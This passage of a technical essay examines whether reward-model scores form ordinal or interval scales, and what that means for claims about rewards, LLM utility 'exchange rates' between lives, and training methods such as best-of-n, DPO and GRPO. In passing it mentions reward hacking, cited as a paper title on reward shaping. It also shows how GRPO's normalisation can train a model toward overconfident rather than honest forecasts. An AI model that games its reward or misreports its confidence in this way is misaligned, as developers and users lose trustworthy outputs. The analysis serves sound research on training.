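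The statistician's conclusion is sound as a claim about the machine. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes Stevens as later asking whether we are using such averages to say something about the players. If we are, the average is useless, because the team could swap its numbers for others without changing how anyone plays. Similarly, an engineer can average a reward model's outputs to check whether training has gone wrong, because that average is a fact about the network, whatever the scale. The rule applies when the engineer concludes from a rise in the average that the responses have improved by that amount.

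Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson added another objection in 1993. At a raffle, the organisers had numbered the tickets from 1 as guests arrived. When ticket 126 won, one guest checked it against their own ticket, then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. The guest correctly used the same number first as a label and then as a count. So we can't determine the scale type from the numbers without knowing the question. This is a good objection to a fixed list of permitted statistics, but not to the rule for statements, which already requires us to specify what we are claiming. Robinson (2022), in *Measurement and Statistics*, attributes much of the criticism to a lack of clarity in Stevens's position.

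Stevens was also less strict than the critics suggest. In his 1946 article, he accepted that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results. He added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, so a slightly uneven scale may do little harm.

### Seven claims about rewards

The table applies the rule to claims that people make about reward models.

| Claim | A change that could overturn it | What would make it meaningful |
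|---|---|---|
| Response a scores higher than b, on the same prompt | None that preserves order | Most raters choose the better response, and the fit keeps their order |
| This gap is twice that gap | Squaring the scores | One link function and one noise level for both pairs |
| A score of 8 is twice as good as 4 | Adding 5 to every score | An interval scale whose zero means "no value" |
| A score above zero is acceptable | Subtracting 5 from every score | A borderline response to each prompt, with its score set to zero |
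| Average reward rose by 0.5 | Squaring the scores, or doubling them | An interval scale with a known unit, common to all prompts, and the same prompts before and after |
| This prompt's answers are better than that prompt's | Adding 5 on one prompt only | Comparisons between answers to different prompts |
| Model A's reward exceeds model B's | Squaring the scores | One reward model, the same prompts, and an interval scale with a common unit |

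Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 4 between two reward scores implies odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring response. The model doesn't support calling a response that scores 8 "twice as good" as one that scores 4, because scores of 13 and 9 would fit the comparisons equally well.

Developers can give zero a meaning by convention. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that answers written by its human demonstrators scored zero on average. A policy that averages more than zero on the same prompts therefore outscores the demonstrators overall. But because the shift fixes only the average across prompts, a score above zero on a single prompt needn't mean that the response is acceptable, or even better than the demonstrator's.

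A model's average reward score can rise without any response improving. Suppose its medical answers score 5 and its answers about the sky score 3. The average is 4 if half the prompts are medical and 4.5 if three-quarters are. Comparing averages over the same prompts avoids this problem, because each prompt's arbitrary zero cancels out of the difference.

Even a genuine rise of 0.5 in the average score does not determine how often raters will prefer the new responses. If every response improves by 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will prefer the new response 62 per cent of the time. If one response in ten improves by 5 and the rest stay the same, the average also rises by 0.5, but the model predicts only 55 per cent.

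The last claim in the table fails more completely if each language model is scored by its own reward model. The two sets of scores then have separate zeros and units, so we can't even say which average is higher.

Doubling a reward model's utilities and adding 5 doesn't affect the correlation between utility gaps that *ResponseRank* uses to evaluate models, but it changes calibration error, which compares predicted choice probabilities with the true ones. Either can be the right measure, but only the correlation tests the interval scale alone.

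### When the average changes sides

Exponentiating rewards preserves the ranking of responses but can change which policy has the higher average reward. Suppose policy A always earns a reward of 1, while policy B earns 0 or 1.8 with equal chance. A has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.9. After we exponentiate the rewards, A always earns 2.7, while B earns 1 or 6.0, so B has the higher average, 3.5.

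A positive affine transformation could never do this, but exponentiation can, because it stretches the top of the scale, where only B has responses. Multiplying the rewards by a quarter before exponentiating gives a much gentler curve, and even then the two policies tie.

The exponential is an ordinary transformation to consider, since it turns Bradley–Terry utilities into strengths, which fit the comparison data equally well. The natural reason to average the utilities rather than the strengths, or the reverse, would be evidence that the developer ranks gambles by the average of those numbers.

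Some comparisons of averages need no such evidence. Suppose policy C earns 1 or 1.8 with equal chance. C exceeds every threshold at least as often as A does, a relation statisticians call stochastic dominance, so C has the higher average under every increasing transformation. A developer can check for dominance by plotting, for each possible score, the share of responses above it. If one policy's curve is never below the other's, its higher average doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, although scores from different prompts must still share a common order.

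### Happiness surveys

Economists have debated the same problem in research on happiness. The General Social Survey asks Americans whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers use the answers to compare the average happiness of different groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such answers almost never show which group is happier on average.

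Without any assumption about how happiness is distributed, the data must meet three conditions before we can rank group A above group B. Nobody in A can give the lowest answer, nobody in B can give the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer must be at least the share of B giving the middle one. The last condition is needed because everyone in B who gives the middle answer might be at the top of that category, while everyone in A who gives it might be at the bottom. In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) looked for pairs of groups that met these conditions in nine areas of research and found none.

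Researchers therefore usually assume that happiness follows a normal curve within each group. If the curves have the same spread, one is simply the other moved along the scale, and the happier group dominates. If the spreads differ, the curves give one group more people at both extremes, and some increasing transformation will reverse the averages. When happiness has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(c × happiness) is

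exp(cμ + c²σ²/2),

so a wider spread raises the transformed average. Two groups tie when

c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

For example, one group might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The first group is happier on the original scale, but the second is happier for any c above 0.45. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, a transformation that stretches the bottom of the scale also reverses the ranking.

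One of the nine findings is the Easterlin paradox, that in some countries, including the United States, people did not become happier as national income grew. Assuming that happiness is normally distributed, Bond and Lang find that both the average and the spread of American happiness fell as income rose, so stretching the bottom of the scale favours the richer years. The negative relation between income and happiness disappears at a c of about 0.68. Above that the relation is positive, but it becomes statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only at 2.25.

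Groups may also use words like "happy" differently. With only three possible answers, the data can't distinguish happier people from people with lower standards for calling themselves happy. Where surveys offered four or more answers, Bond and Lang could test whether groups used the same cut-off points, and they rejected that hypothesis every time. Their test assumes that a single transformation makes happiness normally distributed in every group, so a rejection might also mean that this assumption is wrong.

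Kaiser and Vendrik replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) that most reversals require people to use the answer scale very unevenly, and they cited evidence that people use it roughly evenly. In German data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined. Their argument is Stevens's point about unequal steps, and it is a good reply where such evidence exists. It is harder to make for reward models, because the logarithmic and exponential versions of a Bradley–Terry scale are both commonly used and nobody has asked raters to space their answers evenly.

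Chen, Oparina and colleagues proposed comparing medians instead, in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* (2019). No increasing transformation can reverse a difference in medians, and they found that the Easterlin paradox held for the median American without any assumption about the distribution. For a language model, though, the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst responses are, which may be what developers care about most. A policy that is slightly better on 51 per cent of prompts and disastrous on the rest can have the higher median.

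### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fits utilities to the choices of language models. The researchers gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and asked which implied state of the world they would prefer, A or B. The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted Thurstone's model with a separate mean and variance for every outcome. The means are the utilities, and because the noise level is unknown, they form an interval scale at best.

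Several of the findings depend only on how outcomes are ranked. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Other findings need an interval scale. Examples are that a lottery's utility is close to the average utility of its outcomes, and that larger models are more averse to having their preferences reversed when the utility gap is large. The finding that larger models' utilities resemble each other also needs a fixed zero, because it uses cosine similarity, which depends on where zero is unless the utilities are centred first.

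The most famous result is an exchange rate. For each good X, such as lives saved in one country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

to the utilities of N units, then found the quantities at which two goods had the same utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States matched one in Japan.

In principle, this number doesn't need a cardinal scale. If ten American lives and one Japanese life have equal utilities, those utilities will stay equal under any increasing transformation of the scale. Direct comparisons could confirm the match, just as a person's indifference between jobs matched days of holiday to salary. Magnitudes matter because of the curve, which smooths the utilities and fills in quantities that the researchers didn't test. They report that the curve usually fitted very well, and they left out goods for which it did not.

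The same curve can turn a slight lean into a large exchange rate. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that match one Japanese life is

exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a).

Suppose the difference in b is 0.46, a is 0.2, and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. The model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 68 per cent of the time, yet the exchange rate would be 10 to 1. The rate is that high because the model's choices barely respond to the number of lives. It would also choose ten American lives over one American life only 68 per cent of the time.

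Readers tend to treat the exchange rate as a value per life. For example, Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which uses a similar method, is introduced with the summary that GPT-4o values Nigerian lives at "roughly 20x" American ones. That claim requires the utility scale to have a meaningful zero and utility to grow in proportion to the number of lives. The fitted curves don't meet the second requirement, since going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200.

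The best support for a cardinal reading is the lottery test, which checks whether utilities inferred from choice frequencies also explain choices between lotteries. Davidson and Marschak's condition requires this agreement. The average error shrank as models became more capable. But a small error is easy to get when a lottery's outcomes have similar utilities, because any value between two close numbers is close to their average. The test is therefore better evidence for a roughly even scale than for any particular ratio.

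Mazeika and colleagues also found that utilities stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, spelling, wording or labels of the question, or put it after long software-engineering logs. But correlations across hundreds of very different outcomes can stay high even when the ratios within one group, such as lives in different countries, change a lot.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this by embedding the choices in tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. They used 50 outcomes, five models and five contexts, and set the utility of "no change" to zero. The overall order of the outcomes stayed nearly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The ratio of two outcomes' utilities was much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Some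 of that spread would occur even if context had no effect, because the largest and smallest of five noisy estimates will differ. The ratios also depend on the chosen zero, and they are not the matching quantities that Mazeika and colleagues report.

Context also changed some rankings. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing an AI's self-modification ranked above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but for none when it was a news article.

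The forced choice matters as well. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and found unequal ratings, as Mazeika and colleagues had. With a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an indifferent model tends always to pick A or always to pick B, which becomes an even split when they average the two orders. So the forced choices do seem to contain a lean that indifference alone would not produce. But a lean that vanishes whenever a neutral answer is available is poor evidence of a tenfold difference in value. (Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates.)

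A single utility function may not fit the choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Even with the wording and order held fixed, the models violated strong stochastic transitivity by too much to fit one utility function with equally distributed noise. This doesn't refute Thurstone's model with unequal variances, which can violate that condition. A majority cycle would refute the model, because it implies that the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

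They suggest that such models mix several consistent orderings, each with its own values. But OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of nearly five orderings for city populations, where there is a correct answer, so extra orderings don't necessarily represent different values. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering for everything except jokes.

Utilities that predict answers to A-or-B questions may fail to predict behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)* fitted utilities in the same way, with more than 85 per cent accuracy on held-out choices. The experimenters then gave the models tasks framed as competitions and promised that a sponsor would fund a high-utility or low-utility outcome if the model's entry won. The paper reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. A cardinal scale would not close that gap, because even the order of the utilities did not predict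 how the models behaved on the tasks.

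## Whether policy optimisation needs reward magnitudes

Developers mostly use reward scores to pick responses or train policies, and some of these uses need much less than an interval scale. Skalse and colleagues proposed that uncertainty about the scale is harmless if all reward functions consistent with the comparisons produce the same policy. To apply this test to a method, we need to know which changes to the reward leave its policy unchanged.

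### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n responses to a prompt and the developer returns the one with the highest reward. Applying any strictly increasing function to the reward leaves the winner unchanged, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. The chance that the winner comes from the top tenth of the policy's responses is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 57 per cent when n is 8, whatever the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

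The method can ignore magnitudes because it treats every prompt separately. Magnitudes matter when computing time is limited. Whether to split 16 samples evenly between two prompts, for example, depends on how much extra samples would improve each answer, measured in a common unit.

### Training with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

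where the sums run over all responses y. Adding a little probability to a response changes this total at the rate r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β. If the rate were higher for one response than for another, moving probability from the second to the first would increase the total. At the best policy the rate must therefore be the same for every response, which makes π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). For any two responses a and b,

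π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

Only the reward gap appears in this formula, so adding a constant to all the rewards on a prompt has no effect, even if the constant differs between prompts. The formula divides the gap by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1. The trained policy gives the better one with probability 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.88 when β is 0.5.

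A nonlinear transformation can change the result. Squaring rewards of 1 and 2 widens the gap between them from 1 to 3 and raises the probability at a β of 1 to 0.95, while squaring rewards of 0 and 1 leaves them unchanged. Yet both pairs fit the same comparisons, because they differ only by a constant.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives formulas for the raters' choices and the trained policy. In the Bradley–Terry model, the raters' odds of choosing a over b are exp(r(a) − r(b)). When β is 1, the trained policy's odds of a against b are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the same number. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the trained policy therefore matches the raters' split. For example, if 73 raters in 100 prefer answer C to answer B, the trained policy gives C 73 times for every 27 times it gives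 B.

The raters' noise therefore determines how far the policy moves. Suppose two answers have a true gap of 1. Raters with a sensitivity of 3 choose the better one 95 per cent of the time, raters with a sensitivity of 0.5 choose it 62 per cent of the time, and the policies trained on their choices give it with the same probabilities. Moving further where raters agree can be a mistake, because raters also agree about things that are merely easy to see. The policy would nearly always correct a spelling mistake that 99 raters in 100 notice, but would hardly move away from a medical error that most of them miss.

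DPO behaves the same way, because it replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]. If the fit is perfect, the raters' log-odds equal β times the log of the ratio of the policy's odds to the reference policy's odds. This is the same equation as before, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the assumption about magnitudes.

At other values of β, the policy's odds change by a factor equal to the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. When β is 0.1, raters' odds of 73 to 27 change the policy's odds by a factor of about 21,000. With a penalty that small, the best policy gives the top-ranked response almost every time, so the sizes of the reward gaps have little effect on where training would end.

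### A fixed divergence budget

If developers instead fix how far the policy may move and let β adjust, as Kallus does, the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the resulting policy, because β rises and falls with that scale.

A fixed KL budget removes the need to know the unit of reward only if that unit is the same for every prompt. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two responses that the reference policy gives equally often. If both reward gaps are 1 and the budget is an average KL divergence of 0.11, the best policy gives the better response 73 per cent of the time on each prompt. If the first gap is really 3, more of the same budget should go to the first prompt, and the best policy gives the better response 80 per cent of the time there and 61 per cent of the time on the second.

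### What GRPO removes

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 models, discards more. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of responses, often 8 or 16. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest. Answers with rewards of 0, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07. Rewards of 5, 205 and 305 would give exactly the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes any multiplier. Both can differ from prompt to prompt.

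A curved transformation of the rewards still affects the advantages in a group of three or more. Squaring the rewards gives advantages of −1.18, −0.09 and 1.27, so training would make the middle answer slightly less likely instead of more likely. In a group of two, only the order of the rewards affects the advantages. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1.

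They also work out the policies that GRPO training can settle on. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, groups have two members, and β is 1. Training settles on a policy that gives the better response 71 per cent of the time, whether the reward gap is 0.01 or 100. With a β of 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun report for a popular software library, the figure is 98 per cent. Under the exponential formula, a gap of 0.01 at a β of 1 would leave the policy almost unchanged.

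The division also removes differences in stakes. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting a medical error was worth 100 and improving the style of another answer was worth 0.2. In groups of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that any change that leaves an object the same also leaves the same anything computed from it, so no later step of training can recover the stakes from the advantages.

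The table sorts the methods by the changes they ignore, starting with the most tolerant.

| Method | Changes to the reward that leave the result the same |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Any increasing function, different for each prompt |
| GRPO with groups of two | Any increasing function, different for each prompt |
| GRPO with larger groups | A positive multiplier and a constant, both different for each prompt |
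| KL-regularised training, fixed budget | One positive multiplier for all prompts, and a constant for each prompt |
| KL-regularised training, fixed β | A constant for each prompt |
| GRPO without the division, fixed β | A constant for each prompt |

Bradley–Terry comparisons within each prompt, with a known noise level, determine rewards up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect any method in the table. If the noise level is unknown but the same for every prompt, the rewards also have one unknown multiplier shared by all prompts, which affects only the last two methods. If the noise level is unknown and varies between prompts, each prompt has its own unknown multiplier. Only the first three methods are then unaffected, because they never use the relative stakes of different prompts.

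### Right-or-wrong rewards

For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With only two values, every increasing transformation is also positive affine, so an order and an interval scale contain the same information about a prompt. The division can then affect only how much weight each prompt gets.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a difficulty bias. When nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the question extra weight. They propose a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

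Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the size of the effect. If k of the G answers in a group are correct, the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

They prove that a GRPO update equals σ times the difference between two averages, one over the correct answers and one over the wrong ones. Each is the average direction in which the model's parameters must change to make an answer more likely. Without dividing by σ, the multiplier is σ². For a question that the model gets right half the time, σ is about 0.5, and for one it gets right 5 per cent of the time, σ is about 0.22 in a large group. Dividing by σ therefore raises the hard question's multiplier from 19 to 44 per cent of the other question's.

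Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate p across questions, whereas GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Under GRPO, improving from 1 to 2 per cent on one question therefore counts about four times as much as improving from 50 to 51 per cent on another. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick find that very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7 per cent of the training signal when rewards are divided by their standard deviation, as in GRPO, and 13.9 per cent when they are not.

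Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards as an adaptive step size. They prove that the variance of those rewards limits how sharply the prompt's objective can curve. When the variance is low, training can safely take a larger step, and the division produces one. This guarantees faster convergence under their assumptions, which include that training on one prompt doesn't interfere with another.

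The two accounts are compatible. A model that could answer every question correctly would maximise both averages, so the division would change only how training reaches that model. If getting better at some questions makes the model worse at others, the two averages can have different maxima, and the division also affects which model training leads to.

### Experiments without the division

When rewards come from a reward model, the best evidence favours dropping the division. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses per prompt. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard.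 The model's answers to the same prompt also became slightly more varied.

They explain the gain by writing each reward as a true utility plus noise. When the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their rewards is noise, and the division enlarges that noise to the size of a real difference on another prompt. The same study found that the division made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact.

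Other experiments on reasoning are mixed:

- Ge and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. By the 300th iteration, the version with the division led by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, though the lead later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the versions ended up indistinguishable.
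- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The division cut average accuracy from 0.85 to 0.60 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but for a 3-billion-parameter model the figures were 0.84 without it and 0.86 with it.
- *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by one computed over a whole minibatch of prompts, and not dividing at all.
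- *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also found the three options similar, with a marginal advantage for a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch.

Liu and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by response length. The wrong answers became much shorter, as one would expect from that change alone.

The mixed results make sense if, with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes only how much weight each prompt gets. When rewards take many values, the division can also change what the policy learns. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the reward included a bonus for answers that differed from the rest of the group. In theory, training with groups of four would settle at 0.875 without the division and at 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter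 model trained with the division reached 0.695.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Most training runs stop long before the policy reaches its best form, so the speed of learning matters as well as the destination. If a policy gradient method adjusts a separate parameter for each response, it changes the parameter for y in proportion to

π(y) × [r(y) − average reward].

When the policy's likely responses all have nearly equal rewards, the term in brackets is close to zero and the policy barely changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

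Razin and colleagues formalise this in a theorem about reward variance, which is half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn from the policy. The training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores.

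To test the theory, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its judgements and built a sixth by compressing the true reward's values without changing their order. After putting all six on the same scale, they used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, for six epochs.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
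|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained models worked better than training on the true reward.

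Six reward models are too few for precise correlations, and one of them was built to be accurate but slow. Still, the compressed model clearly shows that magnitudes affect how fast a policy learns, because it differs from the true reward only in its magnitudes. It doesn't show that the magnitudes have to be correct, since a policy would also learn quickly from a reward model with exaggerated gaps. Razin and colleagues warn that with inaccurate models the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall. The result can also support GRPO's division, which restores full-sized updates when a reward model separates responses too weakly, although it does so even when the differences are only noise.

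### Reshaping the rewards

Some developers deliberately bend the reward scale before training. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the objection that Bradley–Terry rewards count every improvement equally, even when a response is already good. It proposes training on

log σ(r(y) − r(reference response)),

where σ is the logistic curve. A related method, from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), uses σ without the logarithm and averages over several reference responses. This gives the probability, according to the reward model, that the response would beat a reference response.

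| Reward above the reference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Logarithm of the logistic curve | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.002 |

In both rows, going from 0 to 2 is worth far more than going from 4 to 6. A policy that already gets absurdly high scores therefore gains little from raising them further. Both transformations preserve the order of the responses, so neither can change a best-of-n result, but they do change what KL-regularised training produces.

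The reference response is essential because the comparisons don't determine the constant added to all scores for a given prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* points out that the result of any nonlinear transformation depends on that constant. Without a reference, a reward model that scored all medical answers 5 points higher would make every improvement to them look negligible. Subtracting the reference response's score removes the constant, but the developer must then choose the reference, and a weaker one makes further improvement seem less valuable.

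The comparison data do not show that the bent scale is the true one. One reason to use it is that a developer may want adequate answers everywhere more than brilliant ones in a few places. Another is that comparisons determine the largest reward gaps least precisely.

### Maximising win rates

Another way to avoid the reward scale is to maximise how often raters prefer the policy's responses to those of a fixed opponent. This win rate depends only on the raters' choice frequencies, so it is the same on every utility scale that fits them. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rates are the only kind of evaluation based on preference data alone. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, an average reward is also a transformed win rate, but the raters may not follow that model.

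A developer can apply an increasing function h to each choice probability before averaging, so the argument supports a family of objectives. If h is the log-odds, the objective is again the Bradley–Terry reward, up to a constant. If h is the identity, the objective is the win rate, which identity preference optimisation maximises. These two objectives treat near-unanimous votes very differently, so the developer still has to settle the question of magnitudes by choosing h. In making that choice, however, the developer is openly stating a goal, not claiming to have measured anything.

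GRPO with groups of two belongs to this family. Vojnovic and Yun show that, apart from the penalty, it maximises the chance that a response from the new policy gets a higher reward than one from the old policy. It maximises this chance rather than the reward itself because it divides by the standard deviation.

### Ranks or magnitudes

The case for using only ranks is strongest when the reward scale is least reliable. Large reward gaps depend on the link function and on when training stopped, and noise levels can differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to importance. A method that ignores the gaps avoids those errors. It also loses little if the policy can improve on each prompt without getting worse on others, because the best response to each prompt is the same on every scale.

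Reward magnitudes matter when the policy involves trade-offs. Zhao and colleagues' impossibility theorems cover trade-offs between prompts, where counting wins can favour two improvements in style over one vital correction. Uncertainty about the outcome creates a similar trade-off within a single prompt. Suppose a model must forecast an event that happens 80 per cent of the time, and its reward is minus the squared error. A forecast of 80 per cent earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.16. A forecast of 100 per cent earns 0 or −1, for an average of −0.20, so the honest forecast is better.

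GRPO with groups of two would instead teach the model to forecast 100 per cent. When the event happens, which is four times out of five, the forecast of 100 per cent gets an advantage of 1 and the honest one gets −1. When the event doesn't happen, the overconfident forecast earns a much lower reward than the honest one, but its advantage is still only −1 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses this problem for groups of any size. Subtracting only the mean gives advantages that are proportional to the correct ones on average, whereas also dividing by the standard deviation biases them.

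Dividing by each group's standard deviation still relies on a strong assumption about magnitude, that a typical difference between responses matters equally on every prompt. Nobody has tested this by asking raters. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch assumes less. It removes the arbitrary overall unit but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps, so it can use whatever information the reward model has about stakes. Results on reasoning tasks are mixed. *Magistral* and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found no loss in performance from batch-wide division, but in the experiments by Ge and colleagues it did worse than dividing by each group's standard deviation, except when the model could already solve most of its training problems. These experiments provide little evidence about open-ended tasks, where the stakes vary most. For those tasks, Li and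 colleagues' comparison should be repeated with batch-wide division as a third option, and with raters who say which improvements matter to them.
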